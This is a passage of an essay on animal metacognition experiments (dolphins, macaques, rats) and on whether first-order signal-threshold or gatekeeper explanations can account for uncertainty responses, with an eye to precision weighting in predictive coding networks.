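# Is precision weighting a form of self-monitoring? First-order explanations from animal metacognition research

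## Uncertainty tests in dolphins, monkeys and rats, and what is in dispute

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognition. For example, a quiz contestant may pass on a question she expects to get wrong. Psychologists have mostly studied metacognition by asking people how sure they are. Animals cannot answer that question, so since the 1990s researchers have let them decline tests instead. Dolphins, monkeys and rats have all shown some tendency to decline tests they would probably have failed.

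It is harder to say what an animal needs in order to pass an uncertainty test. It may need an inner state about its own uncertainty, or states about the outside world may be enough. It may also be able to monitor its own thinking without representing it. The same question has come up about predictive coding networks, a class of models in neuroscience and machine learning that compute how reliable their own error signals are. The animal experiments came first, and researchers developed the rival answers in response to them.

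### The uncertainty test

An experimenter first trains the animal to sort stimuli into two classes, with one response for each. She then moves the stimuli towards the border between the classes, so that the trials range from easy to practically impossible. The animal gets food for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, which in some versions also brings a time-out before it can try for more. Once the animal has learned the task, the experimenter adds a third key that ends the trial and leads to something safe, such as a small reward or an easy next trial. Researchers call pressing this key the uncertainty response, or opting out.

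Whether an animal should decline a trial depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be its chance of being right on that trial, *R* the value of the reward for a correct answer, *T* the penalty for an error and *D* the value of declining. Taking the test is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*T* on average, so declining is better whenever *p* is lower than (*D* + *T*)/(*R* + *T*). A longer time-out after errors increases *T* and so raises this threshold. If errors carry no penalty and declining is worth little, the animal does best to guess every time, and the experimenter learns nothing from the third key.

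### The founding experiments

J. David Smith and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 1995, with a single bottlenose dolphin. Hampton's 2009 review, *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes the design in detail. The dolphin had to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. The closer a lower tone was to 2,100 hertz, the more often the dolphin mistook it for the 2,100-hertz tone. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with a very easy 1,200-hertz one. The dolphin rarely used this paddle after low tones and pressed it more often as the tones neared 2,100 hertz. Human listeners with the same options behaved almost identically.

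The dolphin also wavered between the paddles on the hard tones. Hampton advises against interpreting this as doubt, because an animal that does not know how to respond will be slow to respond and will do other things in the meantime, whether or not it recognizes that it does not know.

Smith and his colleagues then gave two macaques, Abel and Baker, a visual version of the test. Each monkey used a joystick to move a cursor on a screen that showed a box of lit pixels. Smith (2003), in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, describes the three options. Moving the cursor to the box was correct if the box held exactly 2,950 pixels, and moving it to a letter S was correct if the box held fewer. Moving it to a star replaced the trial with a new one that the monkey was certain to win. Once the monkeys had mastered the task, the experimenters kept adjusting the pixel densities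 so that many trials were near the limit of what the animals could tell apart.

Both monkeys chose the star most often around the density at which they were equally likely to answer "dense" or "sparse", where they performed at chance. Seven people did the same, and Smith counts the match among the strongest between humans and animals in the comparative literature. The people said they kept the star for trials on which they did not know or could not tell. The monkeys' similar curves may not mean that they chose it for the same reason. Smith himself remarks, about optimal behaviour generally, that a toaster makes optimal toast and a French chef makes optimal food, but they do so in completely different ways.

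In both experiments, the hard trials all fell within one band of pitches or densities, and answers in that band often went unrewarded. An animal could therefore learn to press the third key for that band, treating it as another class of stimulus.

Results from a memory test are much harder to explain in first-order terms. In 1998 Smith and colleagues showed two monkeys, Abel and Baker, a run of four shapes and then a fifth shape. The monkeys could indicate whether the fifth had been in the run or decline the trial, and a wrong answer brought a long time-out. Monkeys, like people, remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones, and Abel and Baker declined more often when the fifth shape came from the middle of the run. The experimenters drew the shapes at random from a pool of 101, so the monkeys could not tell from a shape's appearance whether the trial was hard.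 Smith concludes that they must have been responding to something like the strength of the memory trace that the shape activated.

Hampton points out that the uncertainty responses did not always match the chance of error. Both monkeys declined most often when the fifth shape had not been in the run. This made sense for Abel, who did badly on those trials, but Baker declined them even though he was quite accurate on them. Hampton suspects that Baker may have been slow to answer on those trials and used his own slowness as the cue, though Hampton leaves this to be checked in the response times.

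All of these tests offered the option to decline at the same time as the two answers. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) had monkeys decide before the test appeared. Two macaques each saw an image, waited through a delay, and then chose between two icons. One icon led to the test, in which the monkey had to pick out the image from among four and earned a peanut if it was right. The other led to a guaranteed but less attractive food. On some trials only the test icon appeared, and the monkey had to take the test. Hampton had lengthened the delay beforehand until the monkeys did better than chance but well short of perfectly, so that after the same wait they would sometimes remember the image and sometimes not.

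The monkeys were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on the ones they had to take. Hampton then ran some trials with no image, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. *Play It Again* (Foote, 2010), a doctoral thesis on metacognition in rats, notes that they did this from the first session, before they could have learned by trial and error that they were likely to fail such tests. On other trials Hampton varied the delay, and the monkeys declined more often after long delays than after short ones.

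Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted this design for rats in 2007, after earlier attempts with rats had failed. Crystal (2019) describes the experiment in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*. A rat heard a burst of noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and had to classify it as short (3.62 seconds or less) or long (4.42 seconds or more). There were eight durations, and the ones nearest the middle were the hardest to classify. After the noise, the rat poked its nose into one of two lit openings. One brought out two levers, and the rat got six pellets for pressing the correct lever and none for pressing the wrong one. The other opening delivered three pellets without a test. On a third of the trials, only the test opening lit up. The rats declined the test more often as the durations approached the middle. Their accuracy also fell towards the middle, and it fell further on the tests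 they could not avoid.

The rat result is the weakest of the set. Crystal's graphs show three rats, but according to a sceptical blog post, Putanumonit's *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022), the experiment included eight, and the other five never declined a test. The rewards may partly explain this. A correct answer earned six pellets, an error none and declining three, so a rat guessing between the two levers would average the same as one that declined. In pellets alone, a rat therefore gained nothing by declining even the hardest test, unless it leaned towards the wrong lever, and the behaviour of the five is little evidence of what they could have done. One of the three decliners is harder to explain. According to Putanumonit, it declined at least half of the easy tests, even though it got more than 95 per cent of them right when it had no choice. At that accuracy, taking a test earned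 about 5.7 pellets on average, compared with three for declining, so a high chance of error does not explain why it declined.

### Why accuracy on chosen tests counted as evidence

The argument came to depend mostly on comparing accuracy on chosen and forced tests, and an invented example shows why. Suppose that a monkey in Hampton's experiment remembers the image on 60 trials out of 100 and guesses among the four images on the other 40. If it has to take every test, it gets the 60 right and about 10 more by luck, for an accuracy of 70 per cent. If it can decline 40 trials and does so at random, the remaining tests are the same mixture, and its accuracy is still 70 per cent. If it declines the 40 trials on which it has forgotten the image, it gets all the rest right. Higher accuracy on chosen tests than on forced ones therefore means that the animal tends to decline when it is less likely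 to succeed.

The gap in accuracy between trials the animal accepts and trials it has to take is most informative when the outward difficulty stays the same. An animal that has simply learned to avoid long delays, or noises of medium length, will decline more of those trials. But among trials with the same delay or the same noise, the ones it accepts will be no easier than the ones it has to take, so it will be equally accurate on both. If a gap remains at a fixed level of difficulty, the decision to decline must vary with something inside the animal that changes from trial to trial, such as how well it attended or how much of the image it remembers.

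In *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez notes that researchers have credited rhesus monkeys, dolphins and rats, but apparently not pigeons, with metacognition on behavioural criteria of this sort, and asks whether the criteria are sufficient. Crystal came to think they are not. When he and Foote ran their experiment, he thought only metacognition could explain the combination of more declining and a wider accuracy gap on hard trials. He changed his mind after Smith and three colleagues published a simulation in 2008. In it, the decline key exerts a small constant pull, each of the two answers exerts a pull that depends on the stimulus, and the strongest pull determines the response. The simulated animal declines hard trials and shows the accuracy gap without anything one would want to call knowledge of its own mind.

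The gap is good evidence for an internal cue. But such a cue can drive a response without the animal having any state that is about the cue, so the data do not support the further conclusion many researchers drew, that the animal *knows* whether it knows.

### Where the animal evidence stands

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that researchers now broadly agree that great apes and several kinds of macaque can keep track of at least part of their own thinking and adjust it. Whether capuchin monkeys can do so remains unclear. Subias and colleagues accept that no single kind of test rules out other explanations, and they base their confidence on the range of different tests.

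One of these tests has no decline key. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen, and the animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing one. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas and rhesus monkeys all look more often when they have not seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, the apes look less often when they don't need to but still look when they do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they just search until they see food. In another kind of test, monkeys bet tokens on an answer they have given before finding out whether it was right, and they bet more after correct answers. More recently, *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* describes six macaques that judged their own memory accurately both during the delay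 and at the test.

Two further findings from the review bear more directly on mechanism. Monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, sometimes behave as if they did not know an answer they do know. Healthy monkeys can misjudge their own performance when an indirect cue, such as how similar the test pictures are, misleads them. Both findings suggest that remembering something and judging whether one remembers it are separate processes, since one can go wrong while the other works. They do not show what kind of process the judging is.

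Crystal argues that declaring a consensus will not resolve the controversy, and that researchers need an explicit computational model of genuine metacognition to compare with the models that do without it. This seems a fair demand, and it is pressing for rats because the results conflict. Foote let rats hear a difficult noise a second time before classifying it, and found that they did better when she forced the repeat on them than when they chose it. This would be expected if rats choose the repeat when they are in a poor state to answer. But in the published version of the experiment, from 2012, fewer than half of the rats showed this pattern, and they were no more likely to ask for a repeat on hard noises than on easy ones. Later results also conflict. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* describes rats that looked behind them far more often in a task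 where the information they needed was there. In the pilot study *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, none of four rats sought information in advance, though according to the write-up a larger group might have included a few that did.

The case for monitoring and control is fairly strong in apes and macaques but shaky in rats, and the founding dolphin experiment had a single subject. This evidence doesn't yet address the philosophical question of whether the animals know they are uncertain. Subias and colleagues use the psychologist Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A monkey can be uncertain, and behave accordingly, without having any state that is about its uncertainty.

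### What it would take to represent one's own uncertainty

A first-order state, such as the belief that the shop is shut, represents the world rather than another representation. A metarepresentation, such as the belief that Anna *thinks* the shop is shut, or that I do, represents another representation. The word "uncertainty" is used for both. "The shop is probably shut" expresses an uncertain belief about the shop, whereas "I am not sure whether the shop is shut" is about the speaker's state of mind. People switch between the two without noticing, which is partly why it is so easy to read too much into the animal results.

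A self-representing state represents itself, not just another state of the same system. If a diary entry on Tuesday says that Monday's entry was unfair, it represents another part of the diary, whereas an entry that begins "I am writing this entry on a train" represents itself. "Self-monitoring" covers both cases, so it is easy to show that a system represents one of its other states and then write as though it had a self-representing state. None of the results from the animal experiments requires a self-representing state.

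A representation's vehicle is also distinct from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. In a shopping note, the vehicle is the ink on the paper and the content is that there is no milk. The vehicle can have properties that the content lacks, such as being smudged. A smudge can make the note slower to read even if the reader never thinks about the smudge. Someone who does notice it represents the vehicle, but he could do so without being able to read the note or realising that it is a note. It is debatable whether that would already be metarepresentation. The distinction matters here because the strength of a memory trace is more like a property of the vehicle, as the smudge is, than part of the content.

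In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the animal literature has conflated two senses of "metacognition". In the first sense, a process is metacognitive if it monitors and controls other processes. Examples include directing attention, resolving conflicts between responses and holding an image in working memory, which psychologists call executive processes. In the second sense, a process is metacognitive if it represents the subject's own mental states. Carruthers suggests dropping the word and calling the first kind of process executive and the second metarepresentational.

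Controlling something and representing it are different relations, and either can occur without the other. A thermostat controls a boiler by switching it on and off, but it registers the temperature of the room. An engineer's report describes the boiler without controlling it. Minds could contain both kinds of arrangement, so an experiment that shows one mental process controlling another does not show that the first represents the second.

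Carruthers applies this to the memory tests. A person might explain afterwards that she took the test whenever she could recall what had been on the screen and opted out otherwise. Her explanation mentions her own memory, but the strategy doesn't have to. An animal could follow a rule about the screen, such as "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is the content of a memory image, and decline if no image comes.

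Hampton's argument for introspection leaves room for a first-order explanation. He separates public cues, which an onlooker could also use, from private cues, which only the animal can access. He rules out the public cues one by one and tentatively concludes that introspection is the most likely remaining mechanism in his own experiment with macaques. But whether an image comes to mind is also a private cue, and an animal that bases its choice on it may represent nothing except the picture it saw. Hampton does say that his list of mechanisms is probably incomplete.

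Carruthers's version also has a weakness. He writes that the animal should take the test provided that a *sufficiently vivid* image is present, but vividness is a property of the animal's mental image. The picture on the screen was not faint. He can answer that faintness, like the smudge, makes the rule less likely to fire without any state representing it. That may be right, but a property of the image itself would still be regulating what the animal does, and it is unclear what to call that kind of regulation.

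There are three positions on this point. The first is that the animals represent their own uncertainty. Hampton (2019) comes close to this when he writes that some of the metacognition in monkeys appears to depend on introspection of private mental states. Carruthers holds that the animals have only first-order states, and that a monkey opts out because answering seems like a bad option. The philosopher Joëlle Proust holds that the animals monitor their own cognition through feelings such as uncertainty or familiarity, and can do so without metarepresenting it.

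Proust calls this procedural metacognition, as opposed to declarative metacognition, which requires concepts of mental states. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives an example of a procedural rule: if something cannot be remembered easily, seek more information. An animal with procedural metacognition acts in accordance with the rule without needing to represent it explicitly. Proponents of animal metacognition do not always say which kind they mean. For example, *Uncertainty Monitoring and Metacognition by Animals* claims "functional features of or parallels to" human metacognition. Proust could accept this phrase, and perhaps Carruthers could too, if it means executive control.

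Abel might move the cursor to the star for any of three reasons when he sees a box of about 2,700 pixels. He may have registered that he cannot tell whether the box is dense. He may find the star a better move because "dense" and "sparse" both look poor. Or his visual system may have difficulty with the box, producing a feeling that leads him to choose the star, even though he has no concept of a visual system or a judgement. He makes the same choice in each case, so we cannot distinguish these explanations by counting how often he chooses the star.

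Precision is the inverse of variance. A predictive coding network continually predicts its incoming signals and uses the prediction errors to correct itself. In such a network, precision is an estimate of how reliable a given error is, and the network multiplies the error by this estimate before using it. The estimate controls another of the network's signals and also appears to be about that signal. It might represent only the world, represent a state of the network, or regulate that state without representing it.

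## Explaining the uncertainty response by signal strength and a threshold

The simplest first-order explanation of opting out needs only one inner quantity and two cutoffs. Suppose a monkey has to judge whether a box of pixels is dense or sparse. Its visual system produces a value, *x*, which tends to be higher for denser boxes. Perception is noisy, so the same box produces a slightly different value each time. The monkey answers "dense" if *x* is above zero and "sparse" if it is below. The distance between *x* and zero is the signal strength, and the monkey declines the trial when it is small.

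In this explanation, *x* represents the box's density relative to the boundary. A value of 0.1 means "slightly denser than the boundary" and a value of 2 means "much denser". The monkey therefore declines a box because it looks middling, rather than because the monkey has noticed that it cannot tell which side of the boundary the box is on.

### A worked example

Suppose that the values of *x* are normally distributed around +1 for dense boxes and around −1 for sparse boxes, with standard deviation σ = 1 in both cases. The two kinds of box are equally common. A correct answer is worth 1, an error −1 and declining 0.3.

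We can work out from Bayes' theorem how likely the box is to be dense, given *x*. Since the two kinds are equally common, this is the likelihood of *x* for a dense box divided by the sum of its likelihoods for both kinds. The two likelihoods are proportional to exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2σ²) and exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2σ²). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the likelihood for a dense box gives

P(dense | *x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−[(*x* + 1)² − (*x* − 1)²]/2σ²)).

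The difference between the two squares is 4*x*, so the exponent simplifies to −2*x*/σ². The monkey answers "dense" when *x* is positive and "sparse" when it is negative, and the two cases mirror each other. Its chance of being right is therefore

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−2|*x*|/σ²)).

The monkey has a 55 per cent chance of being right at a signal strength of 0.1 and an 83 per cent chance at 0.8.

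Answering is worth P(correct) − (1 − P(correct)) on average, or 2P(correct) − 1. This is less than the 0.3 for declining when P(correct) is below 0.65, the cutoff given by the general formula (*D* + *T*)/(*R* + *T*). At the cutoff, exp(2|*x*|) equals 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Taking logarithms and halving gives |*x*| ≈ 0.31, so the monkey earns the most on average by declining when *x* is between −0.31 and 0.31.

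A monkey that follows this rule shows the whole pattern that researchers once took as a sign of metacognition. If it has to answer every time, it gets 84 per cent of the dense boxes right. If it can decline, it declines about 15 per cent of them and gets 89 per cent of the rest right. It would have got only 58 per cent of the declined boxes right if it had answered them. This accuracy gap appears even though the boxes are all equally difficult. The monkey also declines more often near the boundary. With the same cutoffs, it would decline a box exactly on the boundary 24 per cent of the time, but a box whose values scattered around +2 only 3.5 per cent of the time.

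We use P(correct) to find the best cutoffs, but the monkey does not need to know this mathematics. It could find them by trial and error, shifting them until it got more food. The rule it ends up with is "if the density looks like this, go to the star", which does not refer to the monkey's own state.

Signal strength carries information about both the density of the box and the monkey's chance of being right. That doesn't show that it represents the chance of being right, because a state can be correlated with something without representing it. In the density test, the content "middling density" is enough to explain everything the monkey does.

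The cutoff also depends on the noise. In general it is 0.31σ², so a monkey whose perception became noisier would need to move it. Precision estimates in a predictive coding network have to handle the same kind of change in noise.

### The published versions

The 2008 simulation by Smith and three colleagues, which changed Crystal's mind about his own rats, has the same structure. It represents the durations in Foote and Crystal's test as 71 steps. The tendency to answer "short" is strongest at the short end and decreases exponentially with distance from it, and the tendency to answer "long" decreases in the same way from the long end. In the middle, both are weaker than the constant tendency to decline, which comes from the food that declining has always brought.

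Smith and his colleagues fitted this model to the output of another simulation, not to the rats' responses. The other simulated observer declined whenever its impression of the noise was between steps 24 and 48. The two sets of response rates differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average, because the two simulations use the same cutoffs, described differently. With the best-fitting values, the pull of each answer drops below the pull of declining about 22.5 steps from its own end of the scale, so the model also declines between steps 24 and 48.

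Smith's group later made a similar point with real data from about 3,000 trials of the density test by one macaque. They fitted a model of competing pulls and a model with two "confidence" cutoffs. Each model had two adjustable numbers. The competing-pulls model was off by about 1.9 percentage points on average, and the cutoff model by 1.4. A good fit shows roughly which stimuli the animal declines, but not whether the cutoffs apply to its confidence or to how dense the box looks.

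The behavioural-economic model that Jozefowiez developed with J. E. R. Staddon and D. T. Cerutti derives the pulls from the rewards. The animal learns how much food each response tends to bring at each value of *x* and chooses the response that brings the most. The worked example above is a simple version of this model. The full model uses the logarithm of the stimulus because animals tend to judge durations and intensities by ratio.

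At first the model gave no reason for a rat to decline, since guessing earned as many pellets on average as declining. The researchers therefore added risk aversion by assuming that a reward of *A* pellets is worth *A*^*c* to the rat, with *c* below 1, so that the six pellets for a correct answer are worth less than twice as much as the three for declining. The best fit gave *c* = 0.46, which makes three pellets worth 73 per cent as much as six. The rat therefore does better to decline whenever its chance of being right is below 73 per cent.

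This is a reasonable explanation of why rats decline hard tests, but it doesn't explain why one rat often declined easy ones. At that rat's accuracy of over 95 per cent, declining would be the better choice only if *c* were below about 0.07, which would make six pellets worth hardly more than three. The model also predicts higher accuracy on chosen tests at every duration, but the rats showed this only at the hardest durations.

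The model was less successful at explaining memory results. Jozefowiez and his colleagues treat forgetting as increasing noise, so *x* varies more widely as the delay gets longer. In their first simulation, the animal declined the test more often as the delay increased, but then less often as it increased further, whereas Hampton's monkeys kept declining more often. After a long delay, the noise often puts *x* far from the boundary by chance, so the simulated animal takes the test on the basis of a strong but uninformative signal.

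Jozefowiez and his colleagues repaired the model by letting the animal take account of how long it had waited, with separate learned payoffs for each delay. Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the varied delays, which may have been too few to learn these payoffs. Jozefowiez and his colleagues reply that the monkeys had already had long training with two delays and could have generalised, which seems plausible. But the repair also shows that signal strength is not enough when the noise varies. The animal also needs some guide to how far it can trust the signal, and here it uses the length of the wait, which is a fact about the world.

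Crystal and Foote apply Smith's model to memory differently, in a critique that covers their own rat experiment. They take *x* to be the strength of the memory trace, which fades with time, and suppose that the monkey declines when the trace is weaker than its constant tendency to decline. This account also applies to the trials on which Hampton showed no image. The most recent trace would come from the previous trial and would have faded considerably, so the monkey would decline without having to learn anything new.

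Crystal and Foote class trace strength as a primary representation, their term for a first-order state. They are right that the same trace could drive both the answer and the decision to decline, without a second state about the trace. But in the density test *x* stands for the density of the box, whereas in memory *x* is the strength of the trace, which, like the smudge on the shopping note, is a property of the vehicle. The threshold model is therefore more clearly first-order as an explanation of perception than of memory.

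### Removing the reward for declining

All of these models treat the decline key as somewhat attractive to the animal, usually because pressing it has brought food. Researchers therefore tried to remove the reward. In a 2006 experiment by Beran, Smith and two colleagues, two macaques saw between one and nine circles and judged whether there were more or fewer than a central number. A correct answer earned one pellet, and an error brought a 20-second time-out. Moving the cursor to a question mark ended the trial and started the next one, but earned no food, hint or easy trial. The monkeys still used it for numbers that were hard to judge.

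Crystal and Foote reply that this did not remove the reward completely. In earlier experiments, the monkeys had earned food by moving the joystick in the same direction they now used to decline. Declining also saved time. A monkey that guesses will be wrong about half the time, so each guess leads to an average of ten seconds of time-out, which it could have used for easier trials. Crystal and Foote simulated the experiment, varying how strongly the question mark attracted the monkey, and food per minute was highest when the attraction was of intermediate strength. A monkey could therefore have learned to decline because it got more food that way.

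Experiments probably can't remove this kind of reward, and probably shouldn't. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti argue in a separate reply that without suitable payoffs animals will not choose at all, whether or not they have metacognition. Even someone who knows that she doesn't know the answer should guess if errors aren't penalized and declining isn't rewarded. Rewarding an animal for declining makes it harder to rule out a simple habit, but it isn't evidence against metacognition.

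### Deferred and rearranged feedback

Another control keeps the rewards but makes it hard for the animal to connect them with particular stimuli. Smith, Beran and two colleagues did this in 2006 with the density test. The monkeys completed trials in blocks of four and got no feedback until the end of the block. They then received all the rewards they had earned, followed by all the 20-second time-outs, so the feedback did not match the order of the trials. They had first learned the procedure with blocks of a single trial, but the critical data came from new ranges of density. One monkey still used the question mark most near the middle of the range.

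The boxes had 41 levels of density, with the true boundary at level 21, but this monkey had a strong tendency to answer "dense". When it answered, it was right 92 per cent of the time at level 12 and only 22 per cent at level 20, yet it declined equally often at both. If it had declined boxes in proportion to how often it got them wrong, it would have declined far more often at level 20. When Smith and his colleagues fitted a model that assumes this proportional relationship to the monkey's responses, it was off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points when they fitted it to simulated data.

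The result comes from only one monkey. It is strong evidence against the idea that the monkey avoided particular densities because they had brought time-outs, but much weaker evidence against a cutoff on signal strength. The monkey behaved as though the boundary were at about level 16, where it was equally likely to answer "sparse" or "dense", and it declined most often there. At level 20 it was often wrong, but the signal was well on the dense side of its own boundary. Crystal and Foote explain the result in roughly this way, although they admit that the monkey's declining shifted slightly further than its answers, so the model needs an extra adjustment.

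In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues gave people and monkeys a series of different kinds of uncertainty tests, so that cues learned in one would be of little use in the next. Feedback again came only as a summary after a block of trials. Both species still declined the most difficult trials.

In *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* (2012), Le Pelley replied with simulations of simple reinforcement learning, in which an animal's tendency to make a response changes with the rewards and penalties that follow it. He concluded that such learning is enough to explain the monkeys' behaviour even with deferred feedback. Rearranging the feedback makes it harder to tell which response led to which result, but a block that contains an error still ends with a time-out. Over thousands of trials, responses that often lead to errors therefore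 come before more time-outs than other responses do. Deferred feedback rules out learning that needs an immediate result after each response, but an animal could still learn from this weak, delayed connection.

### Transfer to new tasks

An animal that has merely learned to decline certain stimuli should have no reason to decline new ones. Washburn, Smith and Shields tested this in 2006 by giving macaques a long series of six-trial problems. Each problem used two unfamiliar shapes, one of which earned a reward. The monkeys could choose a shape or make the uncertainty response, which gave them a hint. They asked for the hint more often on the first trial, when they could not have known the answer, than on the other five.

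This rules out a learned aversion to particular shapes, but Crystal and Foote point out that a constant pull towards declining is not tied to any stimulus. It should therefore carry over to a new task. They distinguish three kinds of transfer:

- The animal meets new values on a scale it already knows, such as a longer delay. The pull of the answers continues to fade along the scale, and declining wins where they are weak.
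- The animal has already learned a second task, but without the decline key. When the experimenter adds the key, its constant pull competes with answers that are already strong for easy stimuli and weak for hard ones.
- The task is entirely new. No answer has much pull yet, so declining wins until the animal learns something.

The macaques with the unfamiliar shapes fit the last description. After the first trial, the rewarded shape would begin to attract them, and they would need the hint less. Crystal and Foote concede that this kind of transfer is the hardest to model, because they have to assume how strongly an animal is drawn to a response it has never learned. A monkey that has chosen shapes on a screen for years might well be inclined to choose even an unfamiliar one.

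The behavioural-economic model is less flexible because the animal has to learn how much reward each response brings. Jozefowiez and his colleagues think the model can explain transfer between tasks with similar stimuli. They expect it to have trouble explaining experiments by Kornell, Son and Terrace, in which monkeys learned to bet on their answers in a perceptual test and then bet sensibly in a memory test. They add that such a failure would count only against their own model, since another model without metacognition might succeed. That is true, but someone could say the same after every failure. They also ask, as Crystal does, for a working model of metacognition to compare with the simpler ones, which is a better demand.

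The betting experiments also bear on how the published models explain an animal's choice of response. In Smith's model, an animal declines when that response outcompetes the two answers at the moment of choice. Subias and colleagues note that this competition disappears if the animal decides before the test appears or bets after it has answered. Apes, macaques and even capuchins have expressed confidence or doubt accurately under such conditions, so a simple contest between keys that are all available at once cannot explain the results. But a monkey could compare a signal's strength with a cutoff before or after the test, so a threshold remains possible.

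### Declining under a memory load

Another control tests whether pressing the decline key is the same kind of response as the two answers. If all three are habits triggered by how the stimulus looks, a competing task should disrupt them all to a similar degree. Smith, Coutinho, Church and Beran tested this with macaques in 2013. The monkeys did the density test, and on some trials they also had to hold something in memory for a second task. The extra load disrupted their uncertainty responses more than their "sparse" and "dense" answers.

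An earlier experiment by Smith's group with six capuchins suggests a similar difference. The capuchins learned to use a third key for boxes of middling density when doing so earned a reward, but they hardly ever used a key that let them decline the same boxes. Five of the six still did this when the researchers matched the pace and rewards of the two tasks. If declining were just another way of classifying a box as middling, they should have found the two keys equally easy to use.

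Both results count against the version of the threshold model in which the animal treats hard stimuli as a third class and responds to them out of habit, but they do not rule out a cutoff that takes effort to apply. Declining a trial may require the animal to hold back an answer it is about to give, and an animal under cognitive load may be worse at this. In Carruthers's terms, the load experiment is evidence that declining involves an executive process, which need not be metarepresentational.

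### Why ruling out association is not enough

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that low-level associative learning cannot fully explain what the primates do. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) had already argued in *Animal metacognition* that it explains some of the important results poorly. This seems right for macaques, taking the experiments together, though no single experiment rules out every associative model. It doesn't follow that the monkeys represent their own uncertainty.

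The dispute about association concerns how an animal acquires and applies a rule, while the dispute about metarepresentation concerns what the animal's states represent. For example, an inspector might weigh bags of flour and send any bag between 995 and 1,005 grams to a colleague to be weighed again. She follows this rule deliberately and did not learn it through rewards. She could apply a similar rule to bags of sugar on her first day with them, and she might forget to send a bag on while trying to remember a telephone number. She would pass the tests of deferred feedback, transfer and memory load, but her rule is about the weight of the bags. Her employer may have introduced it because the scales are unreliable, but she doesn't need to know that to follow it.

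Evidence of association would not rule out metacognition either. Subias and colleagues point out that people may rely on external cues when they judge their own memory or knowledge. A student who has learned from experience that she usually gets long questions wrong might see one and conclude that she does not know the answer. Her conclusion is about her own knowledge even though a simple association prompted it.

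Crystal and Foote suggest that if new experiments revealed metacognition that no simpler model could explain, researchers should reinterpret the earlier results as metacognitive too. That seems too generous, because a monkey that could represent its own uncertainty might still sort boxes of pixels by how dense they look, just as the inspector can doubt her scales and still decide by the weight in grams.

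## Carruthers's gatekeeper and his later account in terms of risk

Peter Carruthers agrees with Smith's group that association does not explain what the monkeys do. He thinks the monkeys make real decisions, much as the flour inspector does, and that these decisions are about keys, boxes and food. He has held this view since the early 2000s, but has changed his mind about the mechanism.

Smith and his colleagues had offered two explanations of the uncertainty response. Either the stimuli controlled it by association, or the animal was responding to its own uncertainty. In *Monitoring without metacognition*, Carruthers (2004) called this a false dichotomy, because an animal might think about its situation without thinking about its thoughts.

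He then had to explain why people who take the same test say they declined because they felt unsure. He answered that they interpret their behaviour afterwards, and that their reports need not identify its cause. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, separate two claims that such a report combines. "I declined because I was unsure" may be true even if "I declined because I noticed that I was unsure" is false. A driver who slows down in fog may say later that she was unsure where the road went. Her uncertainty did make her slow down, but she may have been thinking only about the road. This weakens the argument from human reports to monkeys, though it doesn't show that the reports are wrong.

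### A hard trial under the gatekeeper

In *Meta-cognition in animals* (2008), Carruthers supposed that beliefs and desires come in different strengths. Mejía Rendón reconstructs the argument in *¿Metacognición en los animales?* (2017). A monkey that sees an obviously dense box strongly believes that pressing "dense" will bring food. It also strongly wants food, so it forms a strong desire to press "dense". On a hard trial, it has some inclination to press each key, neither much stronger than the other.

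Perception is noisy, so when one plan is only slightly stronger than another, their order might reverse a moment later. If the monkey relied only on the plans' strengths, it would still act on the stronger one. Carruthers therefore proposed that some species also have a gatekeeping mechanism. When competing plans are "too close to one another in strength", it holds back the leading one and starts a search for more information. Mejía Rendón's example is a cat that hesitates before jumping from a branch to a roof and looks for a nearer branch.

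Carruthers gives no numbers, but the worked example with the boxes of pixels can supply some. Suppose each plan's strength equals its probability of bringing food, and the gate stops any plan that leads the other by less than 0.3. At a signal of +0.1, the box has a 55 per cent chance of being dense, so the plan to press "dense" has a strength of 0.55 and the plan to press "sparse" has a strength of 0.45. The gate stops both. At +0.8, the strengths are 0.83 and 0.17, and the monkey presses "dense".

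With these numbers, the gate closes when the signal is between −0.31 and 0.31, so it picks out the same trials as the best cutoffs on density. But it works by comparing plans, which could be about anything. An animal with such a gate could switch from judging boxes to judging tones or unfamiliar shapes without learning a new cutoff, which would help explain why macaques decline sensibly in new tasks.

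It is less clear how a closed gate leads the monkey to press the third key, the star. In the density test the monkey can't get more information, and the star just brings another trial. Comstock (2019), in *What Do We Need to Know to Know that Animals are Conscious*, reconstructs the monkey's beliefs and desires step by step and ends with it frozen, pressing neither key. That would fit the dolphin's wavering between paddles, but the monkeys also pressed the star. Mejía Rendón fills this gap by adding that the monkey believes the star will bring a new trial and wants to avoid a long wait, so it acts on this desire when both answers are held back. But a steady desire to press the star might have outweighed two weak answers even without the gate, as in Smith's simulation, and then the gate would add little to the explanation.

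### Is the gatekeeper already metacognitive?

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, object that Carruthers's gate is metacognition under another name. They argue that it meets the definition of a second-order process because it assesses whether the outputs of first-order thinking can produce a correct response, and changes the animal's strategy if they can't. According to Mejía Rendón, Proust also considers the gate compatible with metacognitive control.

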